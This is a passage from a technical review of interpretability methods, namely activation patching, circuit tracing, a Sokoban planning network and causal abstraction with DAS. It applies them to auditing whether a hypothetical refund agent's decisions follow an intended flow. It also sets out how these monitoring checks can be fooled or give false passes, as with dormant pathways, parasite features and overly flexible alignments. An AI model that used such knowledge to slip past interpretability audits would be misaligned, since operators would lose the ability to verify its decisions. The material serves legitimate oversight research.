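A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later MLP neuron to stay within its range in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

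In the unmodified models, none of the successful swaps of a whole activation relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for experiments like Ma and Rui's, although the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters and the check would miss abnormal combinations of neuron values that are each within range. Directions found by optimisation are riskier. When Liu and Chen used optimisation to find the most effective direction in models with easily detectable hidden pathways, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes on a pronoun task relied on those pathways.

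The safest practice is therefore to swap whole activations between similar, real inputs, keep steering close to natural differences, and run the check on later layers. Researchers should also test whether an arbitrary disturbance would have the same effect. Ma and Rui tried a vector of zeros and an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both almost never produced the target rhyme, while real swaps reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on the "fright" and "fear" pair. They ran these controls only at the last word, so researchers still need to run them at the line break.

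### Backup components

A network can compensate when part of it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed similar compensation in several model families after removing single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. If a backup restores 70% of a head's contribution, removing the head will reveal only 30% of that contribution.

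A single swap that changes nothing is thus weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The grid agent of Arghal and colleagues, for example, may still use the information even though its moves never changed after a single-layer swap. Researchers can test this better by disabling the suspected alternatives together, as Maar and colleagues did with the last word and the line break, and by patching in both directions. Restoring one copy of V in an altered run can reveal that copy's effect even if removing it from a clean run does not.

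Positive results can also depend on other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations, which is another reason to use closely matched inputs.

### Swaps that change too much

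Swapping a whole activation transfers everything stored in it. If the clean and altered refund requests also differ in tone or amount, a changed decision does not show that V caused it. Ma and Rui reduced this problem by choosing words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "grief" and "pain". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusion can depend on how the input is altered, and recommended replacing key words with similar ones rather than adding random noise.

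For the refund agent, a useful control is a swap between two requests with the same V and L but different customers, products and wording. The decision should stay the same. The researcher should also repeat the main test with many pairs of requests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that adds other metrics and random seeds.

Even with a perfectly matched pair, a swap late in the network, just before the agent acts, may transfer the decision D instead of V if the agent has already settled on "refuse". Transferring either one would stop the payment, so distinguishing them requires swaps for which the causal model predicts different outcomes.

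An intervention can also affect a model's answer indirectly, through the text the model writes before it. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys were left if there had been seven and four were lost. Steering towards an answer of "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of samples and answer "1" in 58%. To check whether "is" alone had led to "1", they put "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering had therefore changed more than the verb, although it changed the number in only about 9% of cases across their test questions.

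Experiments on agents that reason in writing before acting need the same control. If changing V makes the agent write "this order belongs to someone else", that sentence alone could cause the refusal. The researcher can insert the sentence without editing the activations, or edit the activations while keeping the written reasoning fixed, and compare the decisions.

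## Tracing the circuit that forms and uses a plan

Activation patching can show that the refund agent's decision depends on V at a particular layer and token, but not how the network computed V from the lookup result or how V then raises the score for "pay". To find out, researchers trace a circuit by identifying the features active between input and output and measuring how strongly each one affects the next.

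### Building an attribution graph

Since single neurons rarely correspond to one concept, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs with a transcoder. This is a second model that learns to produce the same outputs from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Leaving out constants, a transcoder for one layer computes:

a = f(W_enc x)
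ŷ = W_dec a

The vector x is the MLP's input, a contains the activations of the transcoder's features, and ŷ is an estimate of the MLP's output y. The function f sets low values to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between ŷ and y, and a penalty keeps most features at zero. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature that reads from layer 5 can contribute to the estimated outputs of layer 5 and every later layer. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and roughly a hundred are active at each token.

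To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active and the words whose scores it raises. If a feature is active on text about bookkeeping and raises the score of "accountant", it probably represents that word.

A transcoder only approximates the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model with transcoders, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To match the original model on a given prompt, they add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders missed. They also keep the values from the original run for the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each earlier token) and for normalisation (the numbers by which the network divides its vectors to rescale them).

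With these fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here, a_s is the activation of s, and w_st combines the weights along all direct paths from s to t. The input to t is the sum of the effects on it. For example, if an "accountant" feature contributes 3 to a feature that promotes "an", and other features contribute 1 and −0.5, the input is 3.5. An attribution graph has the features as its nodes and the effects between them as its edges.

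Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained share of the behaviour by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers group those with similar meanings by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from there to features that promote "Austin". The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features,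 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. But some of the agreement between the results and the graph is guaranteed, because the method holds features before a chosen layer at the values that the intervention directly produces. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

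### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head read from a particular token. This could hide the influence an operator cares about. For example, a customer's threat might make the refund agent's attention heads read from the customer's message instead of the lookup result. The graph would show information from the message contributing to "pay", but not that the threat had redirected the heads.

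Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case of this when their test model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already supplied the N, and the word "National" had little influence in the graph. They suspect the word acted mainly by changing attention patterns. A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graph.

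Error nodes leave another gap because they have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. A graph for one 80-euro claim might show that the decision depends on the lookup result, but the network might process the next claim differently because it is worded differently. Checking the refund agent's decision table this way would require graphs for many requests in every row, and interventions to test those graphs.

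### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

According to Hanna and Ameisen's review of earlier work, the first causal evidence of planning in a language model came from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining only at the last word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same couplet with Opus 4.6.

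The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound were active at "it", the end of the first line, and they activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Those candidate features fed into others that promoted "rabbit" just before the end of the second line.

The researchers then inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they intervened at the line break. According to Hanna and Ameisen, changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

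Haiku therefore seems to use the line break much as Gemma-3-27B did in Ma and Rui's swaps, unlike Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The two active candidates are also a hint that Haiku considers alternatives. However, the rhyme alone would activate both words. The strict definition of planning also requires predicting where each word would lead and choosing on that basis, and the graph doesn't show Haiku doing this.

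Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and Hanna and Ameisen used the tools on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They give names to their two conditions for latent planning, which apply to a representation of some word or concept t:

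- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t later than the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for t.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. The representation would then meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was called.

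The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test because it depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In 105 of them, the right article was "an". Every model did well when the answer was "a", but a model that always wrote "a" would too. The results for "an" depended on size:

| Parameters | Choosing "an" when it was right | Features for the planned word |
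|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of cases | Many active in both |

A second task suggests that the smaller models could predict the later word but did not choose the earlier words to fit it. Given a prompt in which there had been five dogs and four had left, they produced the correct number but the wrong verb, writing "there are 1 dog". A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", worked less well.

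In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph for the accountant prompt has three main steps. The description activates features for accountants and accounting. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its beginning, "acc". Both groups then feed into features that promote the article "an", which the model writes before "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features at the word "is", just before the article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it raised the score of the planned word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero in cases the model got right and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong. When the correct article was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and amplifying them raised it substantially, including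 in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So these models have some of the mechanism even though they often fail to use it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" vector happens to point partly towards "an" and raises its score directly. They repeated the changes while freezing all the other features, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as it helped, so the original effects depended at least partly on the article features.

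The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they also found planning. The "accountant" features seem to be only part of the mechanism. When the researchers steered models with these features, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it.

### Little planning ahead in Qwen's couplets

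In the accountant example, the plan covers only two words. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

Its circuit looks quite different from Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the last word of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" are active. The attention heads copy that information forward, and the model writes "laid".

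To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strongly amplified those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in a moderate share of cases, about 40%, but they often failed to rhyme even without this intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines that the model had written with and without steering, then had the model complete them. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines. Under steering, it produced the new rhyme equally often after both. Without steering, it completed the steered lines with the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The wording of the steered lines could explain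 some of that gap, but the researchers had selected couplets that already rhymed, which inflates the figure for the original lines. They conclude that the models do not plan backward strongly in couplets.

This circuit helps explain why Ma and Rui's swaps in Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, worked at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. If the heads retrieve the rhyme from the last word when it is needed, swapping the vector at the line break should have little effect.

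The negative result on backward planning is harder to reconcile with Maar and colleagues' finding that second lines led towards their rhymes in all 23 models tested. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept it so that they could steer on its last word. Either the steering or the original rhyme word could have outweighed a weaker influence from the second line's wording.

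Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature that promoted "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They used such features to steer the models on 100 openings of simple stories. The steered word often appeared, and the larger models sometimes changed the surrounding words to suit it, as in "had a recurring dream". But only a few outputs made sense, contained the word and had wording that led up to it, and the results depended on how strongly the models were steered.

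Planning in these models thus seems to consist of separate mechanisms, learned where they helped most, with different circuits for articles and rhymes. A circuit that explains how an agent chooses between "pay" and "refuse" may therefore not explain how it chooses which file to open.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training creates little pressure for models to plan, because the model always continues from the correct text. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own outputs and is rewarded for the result, which may create more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this on language models, but the clearest known example of a learned planning algorithm comes from reinforcement learning.

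### A planning algorithm in a Sokoban network

The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) network. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The network keeps these grids from one move to the next, so it can continue working on a plan while it acts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such a network has 1.29 million parameters, making it about a ten-thousandth the size of the largest model whose circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced.

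For each square, Bush and colleagues decoded the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The decoded plans improved when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

To test whether the plans caused behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the network's activations to make it take the long route. For the agent's own path, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. For the path of a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

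*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the decoded plan to the weights that produce it, in a separately trained network of the same design.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels in the network represent its plan, so they did not need probes. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means the network plans to push a box right from that square. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which together hold the planned movements of the boxes and the agent.

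To check this, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

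They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for the immediate next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored lower because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they use other channels that merely correlate with the plan.

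**How it extends a plan.** The network updates each square from its neighbours using small grids of weights called kernels. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version, the "box right" channel develops like this:

| | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
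| First activations | high | 0 | high | 0 |
| After one extension | high | high | high | 0 |

The first activations come from kernels that detect the box and the target. One kernel then extends the path forward from the box, and another extends it backward from the target, until the two parts meet. These kernels encode the fact that a box pushed right from square 2 arrives on square 3. Other kernels connect different directions so that a path can turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue a path straight. Negative inputs at walls and targets stop the path from going too far.

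The network revises its plan when a path runs into a wall. The negative number at the wall spreads back along the path through the same kernels, which weakens the failed route and lets another develop. In one level, the plan went up from a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The network then dropped that path and found the correct turn. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the failed path remained and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

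They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for channels that store moves within about ten steps. The second figure is lower partly because negative numbers in those channels also have other uses.

One such use is choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right from a square, the two short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the weights between these channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so the network can store a second push from the same square, which it moves into the short-term channel once the first is complete.

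Other channels then pick out the next move from the completed path, and the final layers turn it into an action. This explains, step by step, how the network gets from the picture of the board to the move.

### Does the Sokoban network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues count the network as planning in the strict sense because it abandons routes that turn out to be blocked and sometimes reassigns boxes to better targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concluded that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, though it might search in some other way.

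The circuit makes this disagreement more precise. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to estimates of how good a move is, because targets make them positive and obstacles make them negative. But the numbers don't reflect a path's length, although the agent received a small penalty for each step in training. The network usually finds short routes because they connect to the target sooner and then suppress competing routes.

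The researchers used this explanation to make the network choose badly. They started it with two partial paths already in its memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer path was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

If the expected decision flow were "choose the shortest route", the network would appear to comply on most ordinary levels. But its circuit implements a different rule, roughly "choose the route that connects first", and we can use the circuit to predict when the two rules will choose different routes. The researchers had to plant the paths in the network's memory to produce the failure, so it may be rare in normal play. An operator would still want to find such a discrepancy before deployment.

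### Why this was possible in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a researcher can see the whole board, the rules never change, and there are only four moves, so the researcher knows what a plan should contain and can label every square by watching what the agent later does. The network's design also gives each number in a channel a position on the board. After correcting for shifts of a square or two, Taufeeque and colleagues could overlay a channel on the level and read the route. A language model has no such spatial layout for "the customer's eligibility" or "the bug has been reproduced".

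The network applies the same kernels to every square and every level, so an explanation based on them covers all boards, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its plans faded with distance. Using the kernel-based explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, which let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the algorithm is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

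Even this account is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan needlessly. They also studied only one network design on one game.

Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent in a grid world about as simple as Sokoban. They decoded some of its upcoming moves but did not establish which activations it uses to choose them. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits include causal steps, but the output of each circuit is a single word. Neither study explains how a language-model agent forms a plan from what it observes, extends and revises that plan, and uses it to choose an action, as the Sokoban research does for its agent.

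Hanna and Ameisen suggest a way to apply circuit tracing to larger choices. A researcher could find a direction in the activations that corresponds to an action, such as refusing a request, and trace back from that direction instead of from one word. They note that little earlier work has done this. For the refund agent, the researcher could trace back from a direction that separates "pay" from "escalate", so the trace would not depend on the exact words of the tool call. Before tracing, the researcher would have to show, by patching or steering, that the direction affects the agent's choice.

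## Testing the whole decision structure against the network

Patching can show that the refund agent's decision depends on V, and a circuit can show how. But the decision table also specifies how V combines with L, and in the causal model nothing else influences D. To test all of this, researchers make the same change in the causal model and the network and check whether the results agree.

### When a causal model describes a network

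If matching changes to the causal model and the network always have matching results, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to describe patching, ablation, steering and several other methods in the same terms.

The comparison requires an alignment, a hypothesis about where each variable is in the network. In the definition by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, an alignment gives each variable X two things:

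- Π_X, the part of the network that corresponds to X. For L, this might be the residual stream at layer 20 on the last token of the lookup result.
- τ_X, a function that converts the activations in Π_X into a value of X, such as true or false.

Let N be the network and H the causal model. H is an abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to values i,

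τ(N[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and translates the result into the causal model's terms. On the right, the researcher translates first and then makes the corresponding change in the causal model.

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so they use interchange interventions, which insert only activations that another real input produces. The researcher patches the activations in Π_X from a source input into the network's run on a base input, and gives X its source value in the causal model too. The causal model's output is the prediction, which the researcher compares with the network's output.

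Suppose the base is a valid 80-euro claim, so V is true, L is false and the agent pays. The source is a valid 300-euro claim, so L is true. Giving the base the source's value of L makes both variables true, and the causal model predicts "escalate". If the agent escalates after the swap, the swap counts as a match. Other pairs test other parts of the table:

| Base request | Source request | Variable swapped | Predicted decision |
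|---|---|---|---|
| V true, L false (pay) | V true, L true (escalate) | L | escalate |
| V true, L false (pay) | V false, L false (refuse) | V | refuse |
| V false, L false (refuse) | V true, L true (escalate) | L | refuse |
| V false, L true (refuse) | V true, L false (pay) | V | escalate |

The last row is the most informative because neither request produces the predicted decision by itself. The agent would pay if the swapped activations contained the finished decision D, and refuse if they had no effect. It should escalate only if the activations supply V to a later step that also uses L.

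### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps where τ(N[Π_X ← s](b)) = H[X ← s](b)) / (number of swaps)

Here, b is the base input, and "← s" means that the variable or its activations take the values they have on the source input s.

Take some invented results for L. The operator makes 200 swaps and 170 match, so IIA is 0.85. In 120 of the 200, however, the causal model predicts no change, because V is false or because both requests have the same L. Activations with no influence on the decision would match in all 120 and score 0.60. If the activations for L matched in all 120 too, they succeeded in only 50 of the other 80 swaps, or 62.5%. Rescaling the score gives the same figure:

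(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The 120 swaps are still useful because they show when the chosen activations contain too much. For example, activations that contained D would fail the third row of the table. A report should therefore give both rates, 120 of 120 and 50 of 80, along with the score for activations that do nothing. It should also break the failures down by row, since all 30 could come from one kind of request.

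### Distributed alignment search

The operator still has to find the activations for each variable. Trying groups of neurons one after another can fail even in a tiny network. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is right on all four input pairs. Suppose a researcher aligns the first input with h₁ and copies the value of h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The causal model predicts "true", because both inputs are now 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is "false". The alignment fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mix of both. If the researcher rotates h₁ and h₂ back, each new coordinate equals one input, and every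 swap works.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

h_new = R⁻¹(X's coordinates of R h_s + the other coordinates of R h_b)

The matrix R rotates the activations h_s and h_b into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns a fixed number of these coordinates to X. After the swap, R⁻¹ rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

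Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network trained to output "true" when two pairs of objects are both equal, as in (A, A, B, B), or both unequal, as in (A, B, C, D), and "false" otherwise, as in (A, B, C, C). Their causal model had one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second pair is equal. The best rotation reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. A rival causal model, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the same data used to train the rotation.

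A second test shows why a perfect score needs a closer look. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. For example, "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". DAS found coordinates that perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But another rotation split these coordinates into two parts that identified the two words almost perfectly, which shows that BERT had stored the words but not yet computed their relation.

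The refund agent's activations for V could likewise contain the name on the order and the name on the request, with a later layer comparing the two. The agent would still follow the decision table, but the customer's name in those activations could also influence the decision in other ways.

### A price check in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early application of the method to a general-purpose language model, studied a variable much like L in Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. Alpaca was given a price range and an amount, and told to say yes only if the amount was within the range. It was right 85% of the time. The paper's version of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

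They compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The last column rescales each score as in the refund example.

| What the causal model computes first | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.72 |
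| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first two causal models can both be right, because the first only leaves out one of the two checks. The other two do poorly, and would look better than they are without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues tested the learned alignments under new conditions. A rotation trained on one price range worked equally well on another. IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and it was also 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

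They also applied the method to a network of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA still reached 69% at some tokens, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer, but fell to 0% in every test under new conditions.

More recent studies apply the same approach to newer models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) limits DAS to a single coordinate per variable, which narrows its search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal abstraction to study how Llama does arithmetic with cyclic concepts, such as months.

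Intermediate scores are hard to interpret, and Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to explain them in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" from three conditions. At one point in the network, activations aligned with the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. They connected two inputs whenever swapping activations between them worked in both directions, then looked for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were connected.

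In most of that group's inputs, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The activations apparently represented C rather than the final answer, but the two have the same value on those inputs. When the researchers added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable, DAS found an almost perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

An operator could sort the refund agent's 30 failed swaps in the same way. If they all involve prices in another currency, the agent may be comparing the unconverted price with 200.

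### Testing a forbidden influence

The customer's name may affect the refund decision only through V, since the shop has to check whose order it is. To test this, the operator can write pairs of requests that differ only in the name, and change the name in the order record to match so that V stays the same. Swapping the activations at the name's tokens between the two requests should then leave the decision unchanged.

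A swap that does nothing would also pass this test, so an unchanged decision is informative only if there is evidence that the swap transferred the name, such as the agent greeting the customer by the other name. The operator should also measure the logit difference between "pay" and "refuse", because a name could shift the probabilities without changing the decision in these cases. Even if none of 300 swaps changes the decision, the true rate of changed decisions could be as high as about 1%.

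A broader test reverses the usual swap. At every token of one layer, the operator keeps the coordinates for V and L from the base request and takes everything else from the source. The name, tone, product and any threat then come from the source customer, but the decision should not change. This test covers influences that nobody thought to list, provided they vary across the source requests.

If the decision does change, something other than V and L may influence it, or the alignment may have missed a second copy of V or L. Pairs that differ only in tone or only in name help to distinguish these explanations. The layer must also come before the agent has settled on D, or the swap will transfer the other decision.

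### Testing the order of decisions

The log records whether the refund agent looked up the order before paying, but the agent may have decided to pay before it saw the result. The operator can test this by changing the lookup result and checking whether the decision changes, without examining the network's internals.

Testing the order of two decisions is harder when the agent writes nothing between them. The coding agent's flow requires a diagnosis before an edit, but the agent may compute both while reading the same file. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only the final output and ignores the causal model's other variables and its graph. A high IIA for the edit therefore doesn't establish that the diagnosis came first.

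The definitions above suggest a test that uses both the diagnosis and the edit. The operator takes pairs of runs with different faults and swaps the activations aligned with the diagnosis, then those aligned with the edit, at successive layers and tokens. After each swap, the operator reads the diagnosis with a probe and the edit from the agent's action. If the agent follows the expected flow, swapping the diagnosis early should change the edit, but swapping the edit should not change the diagnosis. If a swap can transfer the edit before any activations for the diagnosis have an effect, the agent may have chosen the edit first.

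The results depend on finding the right activations for both variables, and the search could have missed an early decision. Reading the diagnosis late in the network doesn't rule this out, because the residual stream can preserve the diagnosis long after the agent has chosen the edit.

### Flexible alignments can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for every output, each layer has some activations that produce it.

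Under these assumptions, the map itself can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The score would be perfect even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables.

The researchers showed that a map can learn something like this in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on naming the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. A flexible, non-linear map reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

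One answer is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable.

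However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If the refund agent represented V non-linearly, DAS might give it a low score even if it used V correctly. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Another answer is to test the map on different inputs. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An operator should therefore hold out whole groups of customers, products and phrasings, because a random tenth of the requests would be too similar to the rest.

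### Linear alignments can mislead too

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues) describes how swaps can act through dormant pathways, a problem that rotations do not prevent. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which both directions involved are active in normal use.

The researchers start with an imaginary model of English. One direction in its activations records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses the first to set the second, since both "the man" and "the woman" take "is". But DAS can learn a direction halfway between the two. Swapping activations along that direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also shifts them along the verb direction, so gender seems to control the verb. In experiments with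 linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

This is a serious problem for checking agents. Suppose the refund agent ignores the lookup and pays whenever a message contains a well-formed order number. One direction in its activations may still record "order found", while another makes it more likely to pay. DAS could combine the two, making it appear that V controls the decision. Looking for abnormal activations may not reveal the mistake, because neither direction is dormant.

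A simpler experiment would reveal it. If the operator changes the lookup result, or swaps the whole activations at its tokens, this agent will keep paying. The operator should run that experiment before searching for a subspace. Tests of forbidden influences should also start with whole activations, because searching for a subspace could make a harmless name look influential.

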